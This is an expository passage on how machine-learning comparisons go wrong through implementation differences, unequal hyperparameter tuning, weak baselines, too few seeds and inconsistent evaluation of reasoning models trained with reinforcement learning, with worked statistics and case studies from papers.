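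If "the algorithm" means only the equations, the additions affect the score separately, and the author has to show that they don't explain the result. This means listing every addition, giving both methods the same ones where possible, and reporting results with and without any addition that suits only one method. Even then, the experiment tests only one way of coding the equations, and the Humanoid scores show that another way can reverse the ranking. A claim about the equations therefore needs evidence from more than one implementation.

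If the algorithm is defined as the program, the additions are part of it and need no justification, but the author has to identify the program exactly, by its library, version, settings and any changes. "OpenAI's PPO" is not enough, because OpenAI has reorganised that code several times, and the ICLR Blog Track post warns that the later versions could give different results from those in the paper. A comparison then shows only that one program beat another, which is useful to someone choosing software but doesn't show which part of the better program was responsible.

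Many papers claim that a new equation is better when their evidence shows only that one program beat another. Researchers can mostly fix this by writing the new method as a small change to an existing program and running that program with and without the change. The new idea is then the only difference between the two versions, although its benefit may still depend on the original program, as it did for Li and colleagues. Making the same change in a second, independently written program would test whether it does.

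## Unequal tuning and weak baselines

Running one program with and without a new idea removes most differences in code, but researchers may still tune one version more than the other. They have usually tried many hyperparameter settings for the new version, while the old version may run with settings from its library or its original paper. Papers often don't report how many settings the researchers tried for each.

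### What extra trials are worth

Suppose two methods are equally good, in the sense that a randomly chosen setting of either gives a score from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A researcher tries one setting of the baseline and 20 of the new method, and reports the best score for each. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is at most x, and f its density. All n scores are at most x with probability F(x)ⁿ, so the expected best score is

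E[best of n] = ∫ x · n F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ f(x) dx

The expected highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is μ + σmₙ, where mₙ is the expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 20, mₙ is about 1.87.

| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 50.0 | 55.6 | 61.6 | 65.4 | 68.7 | 75.1 |

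The new method has an expected lead of 18.7 points without being any better. It will also win about 95 per cent of such comparisons, because the highest of 21 draws is equally likely to be any of them, and 20 of the 21 belong to the new method. Further trials bring less and less, so the worst distortions come from baselines with almost no tuning. (Real researchers don't choose settings blindly, so a first try is usually worth more than this table suggests.)

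Equal tuning budgets remove this bias, but the ranking can still depend on the size of the budget. Suppose method C scores 60 with every setting, while method D's scores have a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 20. With one trial each, C's expected score is 60 and D's is 45. D's expected best score rises to 61.9 with three trials and 73.5 with eight. C is therefore the better choice for someone who can run only one trial, but D is better for someone who can run eight.

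Variation between seeds makes the problem worse. Suppose the settings' true averages have a standard deviation of 10, as before, and a single run's score differs from its setting's true average by a random error that also has a standard deviation of 10. The best of 20 single runs then has an expected score of 76.4, but the setting that produced it has an expected true average of only 63.2, so half of the apparent gain from tuning is luck. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds, and reporting only the new runs, removes the inflation from the reported score. The chosen setting is still worse, on average, than the one a search without noise would have found, which has an expected true average of 68.7.

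Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this kind of noise produces a wrong ranking. They ran four algorithms on six small tasks, 250 times with every setting, to get a reliable order for each task. They then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned and compared the same algorithms with fewer runs. With three runs per setting, 47 per cent of the simulated papers got the order wrong on Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing upwards, and 54 per cent on a grid task called CliffWorld. With 30 runs, the rates were still 22 and 14 per cent. They fell to 1 per cent or less only with 100 runs. These rates somewhat overstate the harm, because a wrong order may only swap two nearly tied algorithms, but 30 runs is already far more than most papers use.

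### Rainbow retuned for short runs

A baseline may also use settings that suit a different test. The 100,000-step Atari benchmark came with SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict the game's next images and trains mainly on those predictions. Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues reported in 2019 that SimPLe did better than Rainbow on most games after 100,000 steps.

Rainbow's usual hyperparameters were meant for runs of 50 million steps. With these settings, Rainbow collects 20,000 steps of experience before it starts learning and then updates its network once every four steps, so it makes 20,000 updates in a run of 100,000 steps. Later in 2019, Hado van Hasselt, Matteo Hessel and John Aslanides changed a few settings, including letting Rainbow start learning after 1,600 steps and update at every step, which gave it about 98,000 updates. The retuned Rainbow was competitive with SimPLe, and Kacper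 Kielak reached a similar conclusion with another retuned version in 2020. The original comparison correctly showed that SimPLe learned faster than Rainbow with its usual settings, but it was much weaker evidence that an agent needs a learned model of the game to learn quickly.

### Tuning that changes the problem

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed record of past actions and rewards, without acting in the environment. It is attractive where trials are expensive or dangerous. But researchers usually choose a learning rate by training several policies, running them in the environment and keeping the one with the highest return. This breaks the offline restriction and makes the problem easier.

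*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four settings by what a researcher may do in the environment. "Deployment" is when the agent starts the work it will be judged on.

| Setting | Policies trained on the data | Permitted use of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | One | No trials before deployment and no changes after it |
| Selection before deployment | Several | A limited number of trials to choose one policy |
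| Selection after deployment | Several | Switching policies according to their results in use |
| Offline-to-online | One | Further training on new experience |

Many papers use selection before deployment without acknowledging it, and few report how many trial episodes they used. Authors also tend to copy their baseline numbers, so a table may compare a method chosen after a handful of trials with one chosen after thousands. Some authors specify different hyperparameter ranges for each task. Jackson and colleagues object that this amounts to proposing a different method for each task, because they define a method as an algorithm together with a range for every hyperparameter, and those ranges must stay the same on all data sets.

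Their protocol then measures a method at every tuning budget.

1. Draw settings at random from the method's range and train one policy with each. They trained 20 policies per algorithm on each data set.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the returns. The average serves as the policy's true score.
3. Draw eight of the 20 policies and simulate tuning with a bandit, a procedure for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. Each time the bandit tries a policy, it receives the return from just one episode. It favours policies with a high average so far, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
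4. After each trial, take the policy that looks best and record its true score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 500 times, and plot the average true score against the number of trials.

The right-hand end of the curve shows the score with unlimited tuning, which is roughly what papers usually report. Since step 4 records the true score, a lucky episode can't inflate the result, but it can still lead the bandit to choose a worse policy. This happened with the ReBRAC algorithm on one Hopper data set, where the curve dipped as the number of trials rose. Some policies had a lower average return than the steadier ones but a higher best episode. As the bandit worked through its first trial of each policy, it became more likely to get an unusually high return from one of these.

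Jackson and colleagues tested ten earlier algorithms on nine data sets, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC, which is trained to get high returns while staying close to the recorded actions, ranked first on five data sets for at least one tuning budget. IQL, which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well, did so on four. Three algorithms that learn a model of the environment (MOPO, MOReL and COMBO) never ranked above sixth outside the simulated walking and running tasks, and did not beat plain imitation of the recorded actions there at any budget.

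The original papers tested these three algorithms only on walking and running, and the hyperparameter ranges came from those papers. The poor results are therefore good evidence against the algorithms when tuned within those ranges, but not against learning a model in general. Jackson and colleagues' MoBRAC, which combines MOPO's model with ReBRAC's way of improving the policy, beat the other model-based methods on six data sets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

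The protocol counts trials only after someone has fixed the ranges, so it leaves out any effort spent finding good ones. This matters for Jackson and colleagues' other new algorithm, TD3-AWR, which combines ReBRAC and IQL. At every budget it outperformed ReBRAC on six of the nine data sets and IQL on seven. But they chose which algorithms to combine after seeing which did best on those same nine data sets, so a test on new ones would be more convincing.

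### Faster optimisers and a slow AdamW

When people train neural networks, the "optimiser" is the rule that adjusts the network's weights to lower its loss, a measure of its errors. Most large language models have used AdamW, which updates each weight w by

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight), v is a running average of the squared gradient, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. Muon, an alternative optimiser from 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. If the running average of the gradient is M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ their sizes, Muon moves the weights approximately along UVᵀ, so the update is about the same size in each direction.

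Papers introducing new optimisers have often claimed that they train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that many of these claims came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for the new optimisers.

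Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned one hyperparameter at a time, trying every value on a list while holding the others at their best values so far, and repeated this until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. This required too much compute for the largest models, so they predicted those settings with a formula fitted to the best settings at smaller sizes. A full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters found settings that lowered the loss by only about 0.003 compared with the predicted ones.

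They also needed a definition of speed. They fitted AdamW's final loss as a function of the number of training tokens D (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads):

L(D) = αD⁻ᴮ + β

If another optimiser reaches some loss with D′ tokens, solving this equation gives D, the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The speedup is D/D′.

No optimiser exceeded a speedup of about 1.4 over AdamW. Muon and other matrix-based optimisers reached about 1.3 on the smaller models, but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. In the longest run at that size, with 193 billion tokens, a speedup of 1.1 means AdamW would have needed about 212 billion tokens to reach the same loss. Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but did not score higher on ten tests of language ability, averaging 67.0 to AdamW's 67.2.

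Giving every optimiser the same hyperparameters would not have been fairer, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, an optimiser with a rather similar update. Faulty code can also undermine careful tuning. The paper that introduced Sophia, another optimiser with a claimed twofold speedup, tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, which lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. With shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

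### Two careful benchmarks that disagree

Also in September 2025, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) published a similarly ambitious comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 GPU-hours, and arrived at a different ranking.

| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 1.2 billion parameters | 720 million parameters |
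| Tokens per update | At least 400,000 | 16,000 to 262,000 for the smallest model, 1 million for the largest |
| Learning rates for larger models | 0.004 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Settings for longer runs | Retuned or predicted | Mostly kept from shorter runs |
| Leading optimisers | Muon, SOAP, Kron | AdEMAMix, MARS |

Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, the number of tokens in each update. Small batches give noisy gradients, and MARS and AdEMAMix both average out noise, so they should do best with small batches. But in Semenov and colleagues' tests, MARS did poorly with the smallest batches, improved greatly with larger ones, and was near the top at 720 million parameters with a million tokens per update. The difference in tuning more plausibly explains MARS's lead over Muon, since Wen and colleagues searched higher learning rates and tuned a separate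 rate for part of the network under Muon. Nobody has settled the matter by running one group's settings in the other's code.

The two groups agree that rankings depend on when in training the optimisers are compared. Training normally starts with a high learning rate and lowers it towards the end. While the rate is high, the weights jump around because each update uses only a small sample of the data, and this jumping adds to the loss. In an invented example, optimiser X has found weights that would give a loss of 3.20 without the jumping, which adds 0.10. Optimiser Y has found worse weights, with a loss of 3.24, but its jumping adds only 0.03. Y therefore has the lower loss midway through training (3.27 against 3.30), but X has the lower loss once the learning rate has fallen close to zero (3.20 against 3.24).

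Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times as the learning rate fell, and they recommend comparing only finished runs. Rankings also depend on how long the runs are. Muon was the best optimiser up to four times the commonly used "Chinchilla" amount of data (about 20 tokens per parameter), but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. Semenov and colleagues likewise found that a version of Muon led in their shortest small-batch runs and AdEMAMix led in longer ones.

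### Larger models and limited tuning in 2026

Wen and colleagues predicted from the trend in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. But *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports a lower training loss for Muon than for AdamW on models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. In the 72-billion-parameter comparison, Muon used batches twice the size of AdamW's. The AdamW curve for the 30-billion-parameter model came from an earlier training run, so the two optimisers may not have been tuned equally.

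Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, added a method called Hyperball to Muon to stop the gain from shrinking. Hyperball keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant, so the learning rate directly controls how far the matrix turns. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's speedup over AdamW was about 10 per cent without Hyperball and 20 to 30 per cent with it. At 8 billion, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers had chosen both runs' settings by hand, a practice that the 2025 study had criticised. These results count against the prediction that Muon's advantage disappears at scale, but we can't infer from them how large the advantage is over an equally tuned AdamW.

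Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, used much smaller models but varied the tuning budget directly. They tried 23 settings each for AdamW and Muon on two language tasks and two image tasks. From the results they calculated how well each optimiser would have done if they had tried only a few of these settings, picked at random. The table gives the expected regret, which is the average percentage by which the best setting tried falls short of the best of all 23.

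| Settings tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52 | 13.66 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

With the best settings and equal data, Muon's average loss over a run was 3 to 4 per cent lower than AdamW's on language and 17 to 22 per cent lower on images. If each optimiser got only one randomly chosen setting, Muon's extra regret of about 6 points could cancel its lead on language. The exact figures depend on the list of candidate settings, which included some deliberately extreme learning rates. A better list would reduce the regret from trying only one.

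AdamW also did better than Muon on language when both optimisers had equal time instead of equal data, because Muon's updates took more than half of the training time in the program Akhtar and colleagues used. A faster program would reduce this handicap, and Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good code can keep the extra time below 10 per cent.

### AlgoPerf's rules

In *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimisers, Ranganath (2026) points out that papers in this field differ in model size, data, batch size, hardware and tuning effort, among other things. AlgoPerf, a competition organised by the industry consortium MLCommons, holds most of these constant. Entrants compete on the same hardware and training tasks, and their scores depend on how long their methods take to reach a target performance.

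The competition has two sets of tuning rules. Under the first, entrants submit a search space with their algorithm, and the organisers draw five settings from it for each task and score only the fastest. They repeat this several times and take the median. Under the second, the algorithm has to tune itself, and its tuning time counts towards its score. Both sets of rules require entrants to submit everything a user would need, much as Jackson and colleagues require a method to include its hyperparameter ranges.

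In the first competition, whose results appeared in 2024, the matrix-based optimiser Distributed Shampoo won under the first set of rules and Schedule-Free AdamW won under the second. Wen and colleagues note that these results agree with their finding that matrix-based optimisers, and methods that reduce noise in the updates, are faster than AdamW. The competition measured time, so Shampoo's result already included the extra computation in its updates. A budget other than five trials could still favour a different method, and entrants may put as much effort as they like into choosing the search space beforehand.

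### Weak heuristics as baselines

Tuning a baseline does not help if the method itself is weak. Decades of work have produced excellent conventional programs for many combinatorial optimisation problems, yet papers on neural methods have often tested those methods on small artificial instances. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 machine-learning methods with the best conventional programs on eight problems, using instances from competitions and public collections. Each method had one processor core and an hour per instance, and neural methods also had a graphics processor.

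They measured the gap between each solution and the best one known, on a scale from 0 (equally good) to 100 per cent (no valid solution). For the travelling salesman problem and facility location, they also removed the neural part from a method to see what it contributed. Facility location means choosing where to build facilities of limited capacity to serve customers cheaply. The table gives average gaps on the easier instances.

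| | Travelling salesman | Facility location |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic or solver without the neural part | 20.09% (2-OPT) | 6.50% (SCIP) |
| With the neural part | 4.19% (DIFUSCO) | 3.22% (GCNN) |
| Best conventional program | 0.03% (LKH-3) | 0.00% (Gurobi) |

An author who compared DIFUSCO only with 2-OPT could truthfully report that the neural network removes almost four-fifths of the gap. Against LKH-3, DIFUSCO's gap is about 140 times as large. Both comparisons are correct, but only the second helps someone who needs short tours. (Gurobi's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Feng and colleagues obtained reference solutions for facility location by running Gurobi itself for up to two hours. It still found better solutions than the other two.)

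The neural methods do poorly partly because the instances are unfamiliar. LEHD, a neural method for the travelling salesman problem, had a published gap of 0.72 per cent on a standard artificial benchmark, but its gap was 10 per cent on the easier set in *FrontierCO* and 77 per cent on the harder one. Earlier studies usually trained and tested such methods on random instances of the same size, while *FrontierCO* varies both size and structure.

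Programs written by language models did better on some problems. FunSearch beat the best conventional program on large vehicle-routing instances, and Self-Refine did so on the easier instances of a graph problem, but both did badly on some other problems. These results date from 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since, so this part of the comparison is likely to become outdated first. Similar disputes about weak baselines have arisen over heuristics for optical networks and simulated annealing for chip placement. Some language models have also looked like weak baselines only because researchers measured them badly.

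### Tuned against untuned

In heuristic optimisation, Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues say that comparing a tuned method with an untuned one is unfair and that researchers should avoid it. Ideally, researchers obtain the code for every method and tune each one on each problem, so that all the methods perform at their best.

The usual objection to tuning every method is the amount of computation required. Testing five methods on ten problems, with 20 settings per method and five seeds per setting, already takes 5,000 runs. LaTorre, Molina and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in Bio-inspired Optimization Research*, agree that tuning only the new method biases a comparison, but concede that tuning all of them may take too much computation. They suggest using standard benchmarks, on which the inventors of the older methods have already published results under the same conditions. This reduces the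 risk of bias but doesn't remove it, because the inventors of the older methods may have tuned less, and those of the new method can keep tuning until they beat the published scores.

For slow programs, Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues propose trying a few settings spread evenly over the possible range. One way to do this is a Latin hypercube, which divides the range of each hyperparameter into as many parts as there are trials and takes one value from each part. Ten trials cover ten values of every hyperparameter, whereas a full grid of ten values for each of six hyperparameters would need a million trials. No method is likely to perform at its best, but the comparison stays fair and avoids disastrous settings. A Latin hypercube also varies the hyperparameters together. Wen and colleagues tuned them one at a time, which LaTorre and colleagues warn against because the best value of one often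 depends on the others.

If the code for competing methods isn't available, the comparison has to use their published default settings. The new method should then also use a single default chosen for the whole set of problems, not a separate setting for each. This compares the methods without the tuning that a practical user would do.

Patterson and colleagues recommend something similar for reinforcement learning, even when the code is available. They run every setting a few times on every task and convert each score to its percentile among all scores on that task. They then pick the setting with the best average percentile across tasks and rerun it many times with new seeds. Because the choice uses results from all the tasks, it needs fewer runs per task than tuning for each task separately.

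Using one setting for all six small tasks didn't change the ranking of the four algorithms, but a version of DQN that had seemed dependable with separate tuning did worse than random actions on two of the tasks. That matters much more to someone who can't tune than to someone who can. The percentages are useless when copied into another paper, because each one is the share of results that a score beats, and adding another algorithm to the comparison changes that share.

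## How scores are measured, and the part chance plays

Even when two methods are tuned equally and run in the same environment, chance can decide which scores higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote". Five seeds are more informative but often still too few, as these invented scores show.

| | Scores from five runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
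| Method A | 52, 61, 47, 70, 55 | 57 | 8.9 |
| Method B | 68, 49, 74, 58, 66 | 63 | 9.7 |

The standard deviation, s, measures how much single runs differ. The standard error, s/√n, estimates how far the mean of n runs typically lies from the mean of an unlimited number of runs. The standard error is 4.0 for A and 4.3 for B. The standard error of the difference between the two means is √(4.0² + 4.3²), or 5.9.

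A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 6 ± 2.31 × 5.9, or about −8 to 20. The multiplier 2.31 comes from Student's t distribution and allows for having only five runs of each method. If the scores are roughly normal and someone repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. This interval contains zero, so B may be much better than A or somewhat worse.

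The bootstrap draws new sets of five from each method's scores with replacement and doesn't assume a normal distribution. The middle 95 per cent of the resulting differences in means run from about −5 to 16. That looks more precise, but five scores rarely show the full spread of possible results. *RUBRIC* (2026), a paper on classification, points out that five values have only 126 distinct resamples, so the interval may miss the true value more than 5 per cent of the time.

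To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 0.05 threshold, a researcher needs roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

runs of each method, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. For a 6-point difference and the spread in the table, that is 38 runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number. Patterson and colleagues say that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few if the distribution is very skewed. They also warn that a confidence interval describes certainty about the mean and not the variety among agents. A thousand runs of A would fix its mean very precisely, but the next agent could still score 45.

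### Atari after 100,000 steps

Most published results on the 100,000-step Atari benchmark came from three to five runs per game. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained several leading algorithms 100 times on each of the benchmark's 26 games. They then drew smaller sets from these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

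Two of the algorithms were the retuned versions of Rainbow from 2019 and 2020, known as DER and OTR. OTR had the higher published median, but with 100 runs DER appeared to be better. CURL, an agent that also learns to recognise altered copies of the same image, had also seemed better than DER. But CURL's published score used the best results during training, while DER's used the results at the end of training. When DER was scored by CURL's protocol, it did far better than CURL's published score. A similar difference in scoring explained much of the published lead of SUNRISE, which combines several agents. SPR, which learns to predict its own future representations of the game, kept its lead.

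Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean (IQM) for summarising scores over many games. To calculate it, a researcher pools the normalised scores from all runs and games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.2 and 12, the IQM is 0.48, while the mean is 1.93, which is higher than seven of the eight scores. The IQM uses more of the scores than the median does, and one game with an extremely high score can't dominate it. However, it also discards the worst quarter, so failing completely on a few games may not lower a method's IQM.

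They also recommended stratified bootstrap intervals, and both practices have spread. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses both because a few very high Atari scores can inflate the mean. In *Confidence Intervals for the Interquartile Mean*, Burushkina and Thomas (2026) say that the IQM is increasingly common and that researchers typically report it with an interval.

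Some papers still calculate intervals from very few runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses 50,000 resamples but only three runs per game. Three scores have only ten distinct resamples, so drawing more adds no information about the algorithm. In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) found that bootstrap intervals failed so often with few seeds that they advise at least 100 for each algorithm and environment. Burushkina and Thomas offer a partial remedy, an interval for the IQM with guaranteed coverage, although an estimate from three runs would still be imprecise.

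*CRAX* (2026), a fast simulation benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows how precision improves with more seeds. On its easier tasks, the half-width of the confidence interval was about 90 per cent of the mean score with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, so a narrow interval from very few runs may be luck.

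### Sampling and grading a language model's answers

Reinforcement learning for language models adds sources of chance. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. When a setting called temperature is 0, the model always takes the most probable token, and higher values make the other tokens more likely. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least probable tokens.

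In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a question, such as a mathematics problem. A program extracts the final result from each answer and compares it with the known solution, usually giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Testing uses the same kind of grading. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of questions the model gets right with one attempt each, and researchers often average it over several attempts. A correct answer counts as wrong if the program can't find the result because the model wrote it in the wrong format.

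Many studies use AIME 2024, a test of 30 questions from an American mathematics competition, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. At 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points. On a 500-question test, it is about 2.2 points.

Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this uncertainty, because neither gets an easier test. But suppose the new model solves five questions that the old one misses, and misses two that the old one solves, giving it a 10-point lead. If the models were equally good, each of those seven questions would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur 45 per cent of the time.

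Bootstrapping can also be unreliable with so few questions. If a model answers all 30 correctly, every resample scores 100 per cent and the interval has zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that basic bootstrap intervals are unreliable for accurate models on tests of fewer than 50 items. It recommends adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling.

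Sampling many answers to each question reduces the random variation in the answers, but not the variation from the choice of questions or from training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the training with different seeds and found variation about twice as large as the error bar usually quoted. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reported a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs. With that spread, the formula above requires 16 runs per method to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain.

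Researchers seldom repeat a training run many times. *Focal Reward* (2026) averages its main results over repeated evaluations but does not repeat every training run, and *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses one training run per configuration. Both give cost as the reason. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) says error bars are "rarely reported" in this kind of study. An error bar from repeated testing shows how precisely the researchers measured one trained model, but not whether repeating the training would give the same gain.

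### Rerunning the reasoning models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a trained model's score can change with the way it is evaluated. The papers they examined used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, limits of 3,000 to 32,768 tokens per answer, and 1 to 64 attempts per question. The team varied settings like these on up to nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

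| Choice varied | Largest reported change in score |
|---|---|
| Seed for sampling answers | 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 8 points |
| Hardware, five computing clusters | 8 points |
| Evaluation software, two programs | 4.5 points |

Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the seed effect as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but independent sampling of 30 answers can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the upper figure is probably a range. The software result is also uncertain because it comes from one model with three seeds per program, and the other model they tested scored 26.6 with both programs.

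Prompt format also affected scores. Models trained to follow instructions did worse without the special formatting used in that training, while base models, which lack that training, may do better without it. A limit on response length can also cut a model off before it reaches its final answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across tests.

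They then reran published models under the same conditions, using ten seeds on the small tests and three on the larger ones. The table gives some of the average scores, in per cent. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, before RL | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
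| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, before RL | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before RL | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |

R1-Distill had already been trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from further reinforcement learning, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, they judged only DeepScaleR robustly better than the original.

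That verdict may be slightly harsh on FastCuRL. It gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025, and from the reported spread over ten evaluations, the standard error of that gain is about 2. The study's opening chart compares such gains with the spread of R1-Distill's individual runs, but an average of ten runs is more precise than a single run. (The standard error of 2 covers only the sampling of answers. It doesn't cover the choice of 30 questions, or how FastCuRL would have turned out with another training seed.)

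Gains over the Qwen base models were much larger. Open Reasoner Zero added 19 points on MATH-500 and beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned model on five of the six tests. The exception was Minerva, a set of science questions, where it scored 31.6 against 34.9, although Hochlehnert and colleagues say it won on all six. Their summary that reinforcement learning brings "only modest improvements" fits most models trained from R1-Distill better than it fits those trained from the Qwen base models.

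They also take lower scores on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 as a sign of overfitting. A lower score alone doesn't show overfitting, because the newer test was harder for R1-Distill even before any further training. DeepScaleR's advantage over its starting model was about 8 points in both years. Oat-Zero's fell from 7.3 points in 2024 to 0.1 in 2025, which is better evidence that its gain didn't carry over.

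### Starting models that scored too low

A gain can also look too large because the researchers measured too low a score for the starting model. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the scores that seven widely shared papers gave for models before reinforcement learning with those from Qwen's official releases and the Sober Look study, which Prabhu also co-wrote. In most of the seven, the starting model's score was well below these figures. Better prompts, a suitable temperature, a longer token limit or more reliable answer extraction could therefore recover some or all of the gain without reinforcement learning.

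Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a surprising result in *Spurious Rewards*. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, from about 49 to 70 per cent, while training with correct rewards raised it by 28.8 points. But Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the model before this training at 64.3 per cent. Compared with that score, random rewards add only about 6 points and correct rewards about 14.

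Another paper described training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example. According to a summary of the critique by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the model before this training at 51.7 per cent, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. That is still a large gain.

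These subtractions combine copied scores that were measured under different evaluation protocols. A better protocol might raise the trained model's score as well, perhaps by just as much. The critique shows that the published gains don't reliably measure what the training added, but not how large the true gains are. Measuring the true gains requires testing each model before and after training under the same good protocol. Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release their trained models and the models' individual answers, which would let others run these tests.

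In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team reports that its findings hold across several prompts. The team also found that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. This beat every established prompt they tried, including the one from the Sober Look study. They maintain that random rewards can raise scores, and they agree with critics that a prompt alone can produce a similar gain. They had already warned against testing new training methods only on Qwen models, because random rewards often did not help models from other families.

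An independent rerun, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), supports parts of both accounts. With the original set-up, random rewards again helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on a Llama model or made it worse. However, the prompt template had lowered the Qwen model's score before training, and training mostly restored the score to its level without the template.

The rerun also suggests that Qwen had seen the test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 questions when given the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama. On a new benchmark free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

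Another explanation for the effect of random rewards, from Shao and colleagues, is that clipping in the training algorithm can strengthen habits the model already has. For example, the share of Qwen's answers that included reasoning in computer code rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent. Another group argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the results and that the strength of the starting model matters more. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

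### Which findings hold on harder tasks

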